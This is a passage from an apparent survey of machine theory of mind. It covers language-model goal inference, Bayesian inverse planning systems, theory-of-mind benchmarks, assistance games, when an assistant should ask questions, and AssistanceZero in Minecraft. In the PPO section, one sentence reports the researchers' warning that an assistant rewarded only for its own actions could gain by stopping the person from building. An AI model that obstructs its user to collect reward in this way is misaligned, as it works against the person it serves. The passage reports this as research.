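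Malik and colleagues suggest that people may combine the two methods in a similar way, using quick visual recognition to narrow the explanations they then consider through slower reasoning. For a machine, the check is only as reliable as the model of human behaviour it uses. If the same unrealistic model generates the training episodes and then tests the proposals, the planner will tend to confirm the network's mistakes.

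## Language models as a source of guesses about goals

The networks in the previous section mostly learn from simulated people, so they learn only the goals and habits that somebody put into the simulator. Language models learn from text that real people wrote, and much of it describes what somebody did and why. This gives them a broad prior over human goals, including goals that an engineer might not think to list. They can also suggest several goals in the time it takes to write a sentence. For example, because their training text includes many detective stories, they might suggest that a friend holding an envelope over a boiling kettle wants to steam it open.

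In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of knowledge should be separate from the theory of mind. A model of someone walking through a maze has to include that walls are solid, but this has nothing to do with minds. They propose a small, fixed language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", which can describe any social situation once facts about the world are supplied separately. Language models are an obvious source of those facts.

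A prior from text has its own biases, because how often people write about something doesn't match how often they do it. Raw word frequencies caused a similar problem in Block Words.

### Answering, proposing and estimating

Suppose a friend has filled the kettle and taken down a tin. The simplest way to use a language model is to describe the scene and ask what she wants. This takes one call, but the answer doesn't show which other goals the model evaluated.

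The model can instead propose goals, such as tea, coffee and a hot-water bottle, for a Bayesian calculation to test. It can also estimate the likelihoods in that calculation, such as the probability that someone who wanted coffee would take down that tin. Then the observer doesn't need to run a planner for each goal.

A language model used to propose goals may leave out the right one. If it is used to estimate likelihoods, an error can make the evidence count towards the wrong goal. When the model is asked for the goal directly, its answer can be wrong for either reason, and the observer can't tell which.

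To estimate likelihoods well, a model needs some idea of what a sensible plan looks like. Recent models are good at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best dedicated planning programs on standard competition problems, and GPT-5 was competitive with them. But the language models used orders of magnitude more energy, on problems that the planners could sometimes solve in seconds on one processor. Finding a good plan also differs somewhat from predicting what a tired or distracted person will do.

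### AutoToM, step by step

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses and estimate likelihoods. The model also chooses which mental states to include in the calculation, a choice researchers previously made by hand for each kind of problem.

1. The language model lists the events in the story in order, including what people did and said.
2. It chooses the fewest variables that could answer the question, such as a belief and the observation behind it. At first it considers only the latest moment in the story.
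3. It proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable, and AutoToM drops the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. AutoToM combines these by Bayes' rule.
5. AutoToM scores the result with the formula below, and accepts the answer if the score is high enough.
6. If it isn't, AutoToM adds the hidden variable that improves the score most. If that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier moment and tries again.

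The score is

U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The second term penalises complicated models, which take more computation.

In one of the paper's examples, a florist, Kavya, sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model includes the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. It leaves open whether she saw the damage, so it assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693.

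AutoToM then adds her action and her goal. Suppose the language model gives a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet a 0.9 probability of using these roses if she thought they were fresh and 0.1 if she thought they were damaged. The answer becomes 90% "fresh", and the score rises to about −0.39, despite the penalty for a third hidden variable.

With these settings, AutoToM would accept either answer once its probability reached about 67%. The rule doesn't check whether the answer is right, so one bad estimate that pushes an answer past that threshold can end the search early.

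With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. A version with variables chosen by hand scored 82.7%, so automating that choice saved work and lost little accuracy. When AutoToM didn't drop unlikely hypotheses in step 3, it used 53% more tokens (words or parts of words) for similar accuracy.

The benchmark most like the kitchen example is MMToM-QA, in which a simulated person searches a flat for objects. It has 600 questions, half about beliefs and half about goals, each with two possible answers. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoToM with GPT-4o answered 96.7% of the belief questions correctly but only 69.3% of the goal questions, using about 8,000 tokens per question. At that rate, an assistant that updated its guess after each action in a short search of 30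 actions would use about 240,000 tokens.

### Giving the language model more or less of the work

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* describes LAIP, a method in which a language model generates possible preferences and estimates how likely each action is under each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

In one test, a diner can see that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks on until he can see a Japanese one. It is closed, so he goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 possible explanations, LAIP assigned this one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, LAIP correctly assigned the same explanation only 0.3%.

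Over ten such routes, LAIP with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.94 with an exact Bayesian calculation. Some smaller models did much better when code did the arithmetic for them, while GPT-4o did equally well either way. But the full method takes a lot of computation because it makes a separate call for each explanation at every step, which comes to 100 calls for 20 explanations and five steps.

The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate likelihoods. A large model knows a lot about the world but may not know how people act in a particular setting, and it is expensive to retrain. The researchers therefore train a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and use it to correct the large one:

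corrected probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

For example, the large model might assign equal probabilities to a person who wants wine opening a cabinet or walking to the sofa. If training doubled the small model's probability for the cabinet and halved it for the sofa, the corrected probability for the cabinet would be four times that for the sofa.

With Llama 3.1 405B as the large model, this method scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system in the study. The correction helped most with goals, raising accuracy from 60% to about 77%. The method also scored about 80% in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space. But the training videos came from the same simulator as the main test, so part of the gain may come from learning how simulated people search.

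In Ying and colleagues' system, the language model writes the simulator and a planner does the inference. As a comparison, they asked o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, for the answers directly. On the food-truck scenes, o3's answers correlated with people's at 0.52 for beliefs and 0.45 for desires, well below the full system's correlations.

The study also used scenes in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. o3 was about as good as the full system at inferring how hard each terrain was to cross (0.80 compared with 0.75). It was much worse at inferring how much the astronaut valued the packages (0.33 compared with 0.87), which is closer to what an assistant needs to know.

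### What newer models can do

Newer models have almost solved the belief questions in MMToM-QA, but not the goal questions. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, working without help, answered 98.0% of the belief questions correctly but 49.7% of the goal questions, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what current ones can do.

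GPT-5.4 did better on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark in which people talk and may help or mislead each other. It scored 84.7% on questions about these social goals, compared with 94.4% for humans, so its weakness on MMToM-QA doesn't extend to every kind of goal.

Liao and colleagues' own system, PIP-ToM, builds on a Bayesian calculation like AutoToM's. It keeps a record of what each character has seen, heard and done, and uses that record to adjust the language model's probability estimates. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was probably trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but probably misleading him if she had seen it on the table. The system therefore needs information about what she believed to infer her intentions from Kevin's failed search.

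*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler approach called PDDL-Mind. A language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. An ordinary program checks whether each action is possible and tracks where everything is and who has seen what. The language model then answers the question from this record. The whole process takes three calls to the language model.

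The table shows the percentage of MMToM-QA goal questions that each language model answered correctly.

| Language model | On its own | With added machinery | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 67.5 | LAIP |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 69.3 | AutoToM |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 89.0 | PDDL-Mind |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 91.3 | PIP-ToM |

The added machinery still helps a lot. People scored 88.5% with both video and text, and 74.0% with text alone. PIP-ToM used about 6,400 tokens per question with GPT-5.4.

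The two older models did worse than chance on their own, which means they were making a consistent mistake. On questions where the person's belief had changed during the search, GPT-4 was right only 2.7% of the time. An error that Yi and colleagues describe may explain why. Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, without accounting for her leaving them. If she had been looking for chips, she would probably have taken them.

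A model that scores near 50% may still be making the same mistake. If it got every question wrong for one of the four types of goal, and two-thirds of the others right, it would score exactly 50%.

Other tests also give mixed results. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models that can interpret images. In one task, the models had to follow instructions from someone who couldn't see all the objects the models could see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored this difference in viewpoint on 78% of trials, as children tend to. Reasoning fixed the problem for several models.

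The other task used animated triangles, much like Heider and Simmel's film. The models' descriptions of simple goal-directed movement were close to those of typical adults. But when one triangle seemed to be trying to influence the other's mind, the models attributed too little intention to it. No single model was the closest to typical adults on both tasks.

### Preferences from a long record of choices

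An assistant may also need to learn someone's lasting tastes from many choices. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on a benchmark where users reveal their preferences through behaviour and choices instead of stating them. GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, scored 45.6 with histories of up to 32,000 tokens and 41.4 with histories of up to 128,000. A specialised system built on a much smaller model scored 62.9 and 51.9 at the same lengths. The added components helped here too, but their advantage shrank as the history grew.

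Many tests of "implicit" preferences don't involve watching what people do. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark in which users hint at their tastes through rhetorical questions, metaphors and emotional remarks, or describe experiences that changed their minds. In an earlier benchmark, the assistant offers four options and the user picks one and comments on it. These tests measure whether a model can understand hints. That ability is useful in a chatbot, but the tests don't show whether the model can learn from someone's actions.

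The LAIP researchers tested a case closer to the kitchen problem. Carol is planning a birthday meal for her colleague Alice and has seen her choose food four times. Three times, Alice was ill or had few options, so she ate something she didn't especially like. The other time, she chose Thai food. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food, while a direct answer gave them 4.7%. The direct answer put 62.2% on explanations such as a taste for plain or comfort food, because it treated every meal as a free choice. This was a single invented case with a simulated Alice, but a real user could easily be misread in the same way.

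### What the benchmarks measure

Yi and colleagues argue that these benchmarks mainly test bookkeeping. Sonnet 4.5's large improvement came from adding a program that tracks objects and people but does not model goals. If they are right, GPT-5.4 may have scored 49.7% because it lost track of the story, not because it is bad at inferring goals. High scores with added software are also weak evidence of how well a system would do in a real kitchen, where nobody supplies a neat list of events.

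The researchers examined 40 of the mistakes that GPT-4o still made with PDDL-Mind. They traced 13 to a faulty record and 27, including the one about Karen's chips, to faulty reasoning from a correct record. The program also depended on rules that the researchers had written for these benchmarks, such as one for what happens when someone opens a container. When GPT-4o had to write the rules itself, its overall score on MMToM-QA fell from 88.3% to 74.9%.

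The benchmark's answers also assume that people take what they want as soon as they see it. But a person might notice the chips, keep looking for a drink, and come back for the chips later. A system that always makes the benchmark's assumption could score well and still misread that person.

A model's answer may also depend on how someone words the problem. Yi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which small changes to familiar false-belief stories made language models fail. Those models are now old, but newer ones can make the opposite mistake of ignoring a change that matters. In Ying and colleagues' mazes, o3's correlation with people's answers was 0.73 when each key opened one door, and 0.52 when the instructions said that keys could be reused. The full system's correlations were 0.79 and 0.75. This evidence is modest because only 16 mazes had reusable keys, and o3 did as well as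 the full system under two other unusual rules.

### Stereotyped guesses

A language model's prior reflects what people have written about others, including the writers' prejudices. The LAIP researchers warn that a model may propose stereotyped explanations and that an assistant could then entrench them. They didn't measure how often this happens.

When the prior contains a stereotype, a user who doesn't fit it has to give more evidence of what they want. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that an 80-year-old customer wants the simplest phone in the shop rather than an advanced one. She compares cameras and then asks about processor speed, and each of these actions is three times as likely if she wants an advanced phone. The assistant is now only 50% sure that she wants an advanced phone. If it had started at 50%, it would now be 90% sure.

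More evidence can eventually correct a bad prior, but stereotypes can also affect the proposals and the likelihoods. If the model never proposes that she wants an advanced phone, her questions can't count as evidence for that goal. If it assumes that she is asking on behalf of a grandson, it may treat those questions as almost no evidence of her own wishes. People make similar assumptions, as Roth and Marsella's participant did about the bus driver, but a widely used assistant could make the same wrong assumption about millions of people.

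Using one language model for every step makes this harder to catch, just as a planner tends to confirm a network's mistakes when both rely on the same model of human behavior. Data on how people actually behave would be a better check than another answer from the same language model.

### Probabilities that can't be taken at face value

An assistant also needs a reliable estimate of how likely each guess is to be right. Its probabilities are calibrated if guesses given 80% are right about 80% of the time. A benchmark that only counts correct answers doesn't measure calibration, because a model gets the same credit whether it gave the right answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

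Using Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee calibration either. Liao and colleagues caution that PIP-ToM's scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities, because its adjustments are rules of thumb. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that AutoToM's likelihood estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

Similar hypotheses can also distort the prior. If a language model proposes coffee, green tea, black tea and tea with milk, and the calculation gives each the same prior, tea starts with a 75% probability only because the model listed three kinds. An assistant should merge overlapping goals or split one prior among them before it considers any evidence.

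Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to produce goals and their probabilities in one step. This is a form of amortization, but nobody has to label the true goals. The training reward is

R = Σ q × log(likelihood × prior) + H(q)

Here q is the probability the model gives to each goal, and H(q) is the entropy of those probabilities. In the kitchen example from the first section, likelihood times prior was 0.40 for tea, 0.04 for coffee and 0.01 for a hot-water bottle. A model that is certain of tea gets a reward of −0.92, and one that splits its probability evenly gets −1.81. The correct posterior (0.89, 0.09 and 0.02) gets −0.80, the highest possible reward.

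Small models trained this way were more accurate than slower model-based methods on grid-world and household tasks, and used less compute. But the reward only trains the model to match the likelihoods it is given. In the household tasks, another language model supplied those likelihoods, so the trained model could learn the other model's misjudgements about people.

The alternative is to estimate a user's preferences from their own choices. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested this with simulated users whose true preferences were known. Language models with a memory of past choices were poor at recovering the full range of a user's preferences. A separate statistical estimator did better, and its estimates stayed just as good when a language model could occasionally override its decisions.

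If someone drinks tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on the rest, an assistant that is 99% sure she will want tea has identified her favourite correctly. But it will be wrong on two mornings out of five and will have no reason to check. On the first morning, the assistant may have only a language model's guess to go on. After a few months, it should give much more weight to its record of what she drank than to that guess.

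## When the observed person helps the observer

In daily life, people often know that someone is watching and want the observer to guess their goal correctly, but most of the methods described so far treat them as if they didn't know. A friend who wants tea can say so, point at the tin, hold it up a moment longer than she needs to, or call out "no, the other one" when someone passes her the coffee. Her help reduces how much behaviour the observer has to see and how many explanations are left to test, though she has to do some of the work.

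### Showing and doing

Someone cooking chicken for dinner washes her hands and gets on with it. If a beginner is watching, she may make a point of washing them thoroughly where he can see. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to introduce a model of teaching by demonstration. In the model, a person who is just doing a task follows the Boltzmann rule. A person who is showing it considers what an observer would conclude from each path she could take:

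P(path | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

P(goal | path) is the probability an inverse planner would give her goal after seeing the path, and α (alpha) sets how strongly she favours the clearest path. Suppose two equally short paths lead to her goal, and an observer would give that goal a probability of 0.8 after seeing one and 0.5 after seeing the other. She takes each path half the time if she is just doing the task, but if she is showing it to the observer, she takes the clearer path 62% of the time at α = 1 and 80% at α = 3.

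Ho and colleagues tested this with 59 people, who moved through a grid with three possible goals. They paid some participants for reaching the right goal, and others according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that participants who were showing their moves to a partner would favour a particular path. These participants took it on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

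In a second experiment, tiles of three colours could each be safe or take away points, and the 58 participants knew which were which. Those who were showing which colours were safe wandered over several safe colours and looped back across them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but earned just as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, also learned the rewards better from their paths.

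An observer who expects efficiency could easily take those loops for mistakes. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetition and exaggeration carry special meaning only because both people understand that the actor is trying to convey something. The actor can also use words. *Show or Tell?* found that language is more likely than demonstration to convey nuances, but suffers more when teacher and learner see different things.

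### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this kind of cooperation into a game between a person, H, and a robot, R. It works like an MDP with states S and two players, whose actions (from the sets Aᴴ and Aᴿ) together determine the transitions, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). The rest of the game consists of:

- a set of possible reward parameters, Θ, one of which, θ (theta), describes what the person wants
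- a reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which pays both players the same amount
- starting probabilities, P₀(s, θ), which both players know
- a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both earn more reward when the robot knows what she wants. The robot also doesn't come to want tea for itself, because its reward comes from helping her get what she wants.

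Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can play optimally even if the robot remembers only the current state and its posterior over θ. This reduces the game to a single-agent POMDP, though large assistance games still need approximate methods such as AssistanceZero.

They also prove that the person should sometimes act differently from an expert working alone. In their example, she and the robot make paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

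Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this would infer that θ is below 0.5, plan for the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

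When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. At the lower limit, two staples now and 90 later are worth 92(1 − θ) = 51, the same as one of each now and 50 of each later.

Even doing nothing can be informative. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would be wasteful if she were cooking alone, but with the robot watching, picking up any ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse it about the recipe.

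These solutions assume the players can agree beforehand on what each action means. A robot that hadn't agreed to these meanings might conclude that the person who waited had lost interest in cooking.

### Making sense of an ambiguous request

People often leave out details that the listener can work out from what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that uses both sources. CLIPS assumes that the person makes a rough plan for both of them, carries out her own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. At some point she may mention a few of the planned actions. A language model estimates how likely her words are, given those actions. In simplified form, the inference is

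P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose four gems are equally likely to be her goal (the numbers in this example are invented). She asks for a red key. Her request has a probability of 0.3 if she wants the yellow or blue gem and 0.02 otherwise. Her steps have a probability of 0.5 if she wants the yellow or green gem and 0.05 otherwise. Her words alone make yellow 47% likely, and her steps alone make it 45% likely. Together, they make it 85% likely.

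In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS works out from her movements which one she means. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both.

CLIPS learns from the person's actions but not from its own. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still might infer that her plan didn't require its help. CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across her possible goals, so it can help before it knows which goal she has. For example, if she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

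The table compares CLIPS with versions that use less information, on 30 of these puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated household. Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS.

| What the assistant uses | True gem: probability | Gem puzzles: plan length | True household goal: probability | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
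| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| The literal request, without inferring a goal | – | 1.54–1.55 | – | 1.48 |

One hundred people also judged the gem puzzles. They gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67, and CLIPS's goal judgments correlated with theirs at 0.93.

The helpfulness results are less certain than the accuracy results because the person receiving help was a simulation that planned for both players, as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also tested every possible goal, which was feasible because there were at most 12. It could not ask which key she meant.

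### What a question is worth

Asking takes the user's time, so an assistant needs some way to decide whether a question is worth it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare how well the assistant expects to do with and without the answer:

value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now

The assistant asks only if this value is greater than the cost to the user.

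Suppose the friend wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. Making tea now has an expected value of 6. Asking first raises this to 10, and the gain of 4 outweighs the 1 lost by asking. If tea were 95% likely, asking would gain only 0.5, so the assistant should just make tea. It should also make tea if she would be nearly as happy with either drink. With the original probabilities, if the wrong drink were worth 9, asking would gain only 0.4.

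A question can remove more uncertainty than another and still be less valuable. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer either of two mugs but hardly cares which she gets. Asking about mugs removes 1 bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits removed by asking about drinks, but is worth almost nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant with two others that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, the other two were about as accurate but, with one of the language models tested, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

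Dong and colleagues report that their untuned method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, the assistant earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, and lost points for each question it asked. At 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An assistant that valued questions correctly shouldn't lose points on average by asking them, so this one probably overestimated the value of the answers.

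Sometimes acting and letting the user object takes less effort than asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of their test in which simulated users could correct a wrong answer. Their assistant then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. For example, reaching for the tea tin can serve as a question if the friend can still say "coffee, please" before anyone pours the water.

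This works only if people notice mistakes, and clarifying questions may make them less likely to check for them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask such questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people also spent less time checking the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in the part of the decision that a question had covered. An assistant that treats acceptance as evidence of a good guess could therefore become more confident in a mistake.

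### How well language models ask

In 2023, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* reported that a language model asking free-form questions could sometimes learn people's preferences more accurately than older methods, and with less effort from the people. Later tests show that the results depend heavily on which questions the model asks. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, now old, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The success rate ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences.

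One of these users wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. A model that asked general questions learned this from its third question. Another model asked about regional dishes and festivals first, and didn't ask about dietary needs until its fifth question.

Some models don't ask the user for missing information at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have replaced all three, but more reasoning may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set it to reason at length, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

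Training can improve the questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model trained to ask questions that are relevant to a programming task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1, though the users were simulated.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* also tested its trained assistant on 76 people, who described a photograph and answered questions until they wanted the assistant to produce an image. In simulations, the assistant had recovered 27.7% of missing details before training and 78.2% after. With real people, the trained assistant's images matched the photographs better than the untrained one's. People also gave the trained assistant fewer answers per round, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of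 534.

The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but its exchanges averaged 267 words instead of 195. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The task was also easier than many real ones, because people could look at exactly what they wanted throughout. Someone planning a holiday may not know what she wants until she sees some options.

The form of a question also affects the burden. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants found it much less demanding to convey how a robot should behave by commenting freely on videos of it than by making up to 153 choices between pairs of settings. Dong and colleagues' formula doesn't capture this difference because it assigns every question the same burden.

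### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

If people choose informative actions, an observer who knows this can learn more from each one. But the observer may be wrong about what the person is doing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching.

In their example, the robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed but not whether walking on grass is. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses either equally often, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose two robots start at a 50% probability that grass is allowed and see a woman walk on the pavement. The literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, lowers the probability to 33%. The pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers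 it to zero because a teacher would have used the grass. If she was just walking and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot has wrongly ruled it out after one walk.

The opposite mistake is less serious. If she is teaching that grass is off limits, the literal robot learns too slowly, but after four walks on the pavement it puts the chance that grass is allowed at only 6%.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game where person and robot share a payoff. They rank the four pairings from best to worst, allowing for ties:

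1. a teaching person with a pedagogic robot
2. a teaching person with a literal robot
3. an ordinary person with a literal robot
4. an ordinary person with a pedagogic robot

A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal robot does. Teaching is aimed at a literal robot, so it helps that robot at least as much as ordinary behaviour does. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for an ordinary person. So a literal robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour does at least as well as a pedagogic robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

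The proof doesn't rule out the pedagogic robot doing best with people who are teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this using the coloured-tile paths from Ho and colleagues' experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

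Giving the robot a model of people that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour didn't help either. The model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan use a small numerical example, adapted here to a kitchen, to show how a model can predict actions better without inferring goals better. Three people want tea and six want coffee. One of the tea drinkers and two of the coffee drinkers fetch milk first, and the rest go straight to the tin for their drink. One model correctly predicts that a third of each group will fetch milk first. Another wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the coffee drinkers will.

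If the observer wrongly assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, the correct model gives anyone fetching milk a 50% chance of wanting coffee. The wrong model gives them a 67% chance, which is the true proportion, because its error happens to cancel out the error in the observer's prior.

Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, instead of robots that assume more about their teachers. A literal robot still benefits when people choose to teach it, as the standard algorithm did in Ho and colleagues' study. An assistant can also ask a question, so that the reply is clearly meant for it. It would be riskier to treat everything the friend does as a message, because some actions, such as moving the tea tin to wipe the shelf, probably aren't meant to tell the assistant anything.

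## Training an assistant to infer goals at scale

CLIPS, the assistant that fetched keys, had at most 12 possible goals to consider, so it could plan for each one. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to test one at a time. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to help a simulated person until the network can recognise what a real person is trying to build.

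### Building someone else's house

The task takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. One player, the human, can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't, and the two can't talk. They share a plot of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. That makes more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment.

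A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one usually loses them 1. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers used different houses for training and testing. The assistant can do some jobs with little knowledge of the blueprint, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs much more specific information to add the final decorations.

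To make this assistance game easier to solve, the researchers fix a human model, a program that predicts how likely a person with a given blueprint is to take each action. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, which makes the game a single-agent POMDP with a hidden blueprint. The drawback is that the assistant learns to help the kind of person the model describes, who may act differently from real people.

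### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built nothing

The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint. With the blueprint hidden, it built 0.0% of the house on average.

Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong. If a block has a 30% chance of being right, placing it loses 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), while doing nothing loses none. Building raises the expected score only when the assistant is right more than half the time, so it learns to stop building before it has learned to guess. The reward is also very noisy because it includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and because a session can last 1,500 steps.

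The best version of PPO built 7.2% of the house. It had no memory of earlier steps, received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and was rewarded only for its own actions. The researchers note that rewarding the assistant this way is risky, because it could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. When they also trained the PPO network to predict the blueprint, keeping all other settings the same, it built only 2.8%. Predicting the goal apparently doesn't help much unless the assistant uses the prediction to choose its actions.

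### Four outputs and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules of the game. In the building task, what happens next depends on the person, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its network takes in the history of the session and produces four outputs:

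- a policy, which gives each possible assistant action a probability
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action

The goal prediction keeps the huge number of possible houses manageable by using 11,000 probabilities (1,100 cells times ten block types) instead of one for every possible house. However, it treats the cells separately, so it can't represent how they depend on each other. If the walls will be either all oak or all stone, the network can give each wall cell a 50% chance of oak, but the prediction won't show that the cells will match. Once the person places a stone block, the network makes a new prediction and can switch every wall cell to stone.

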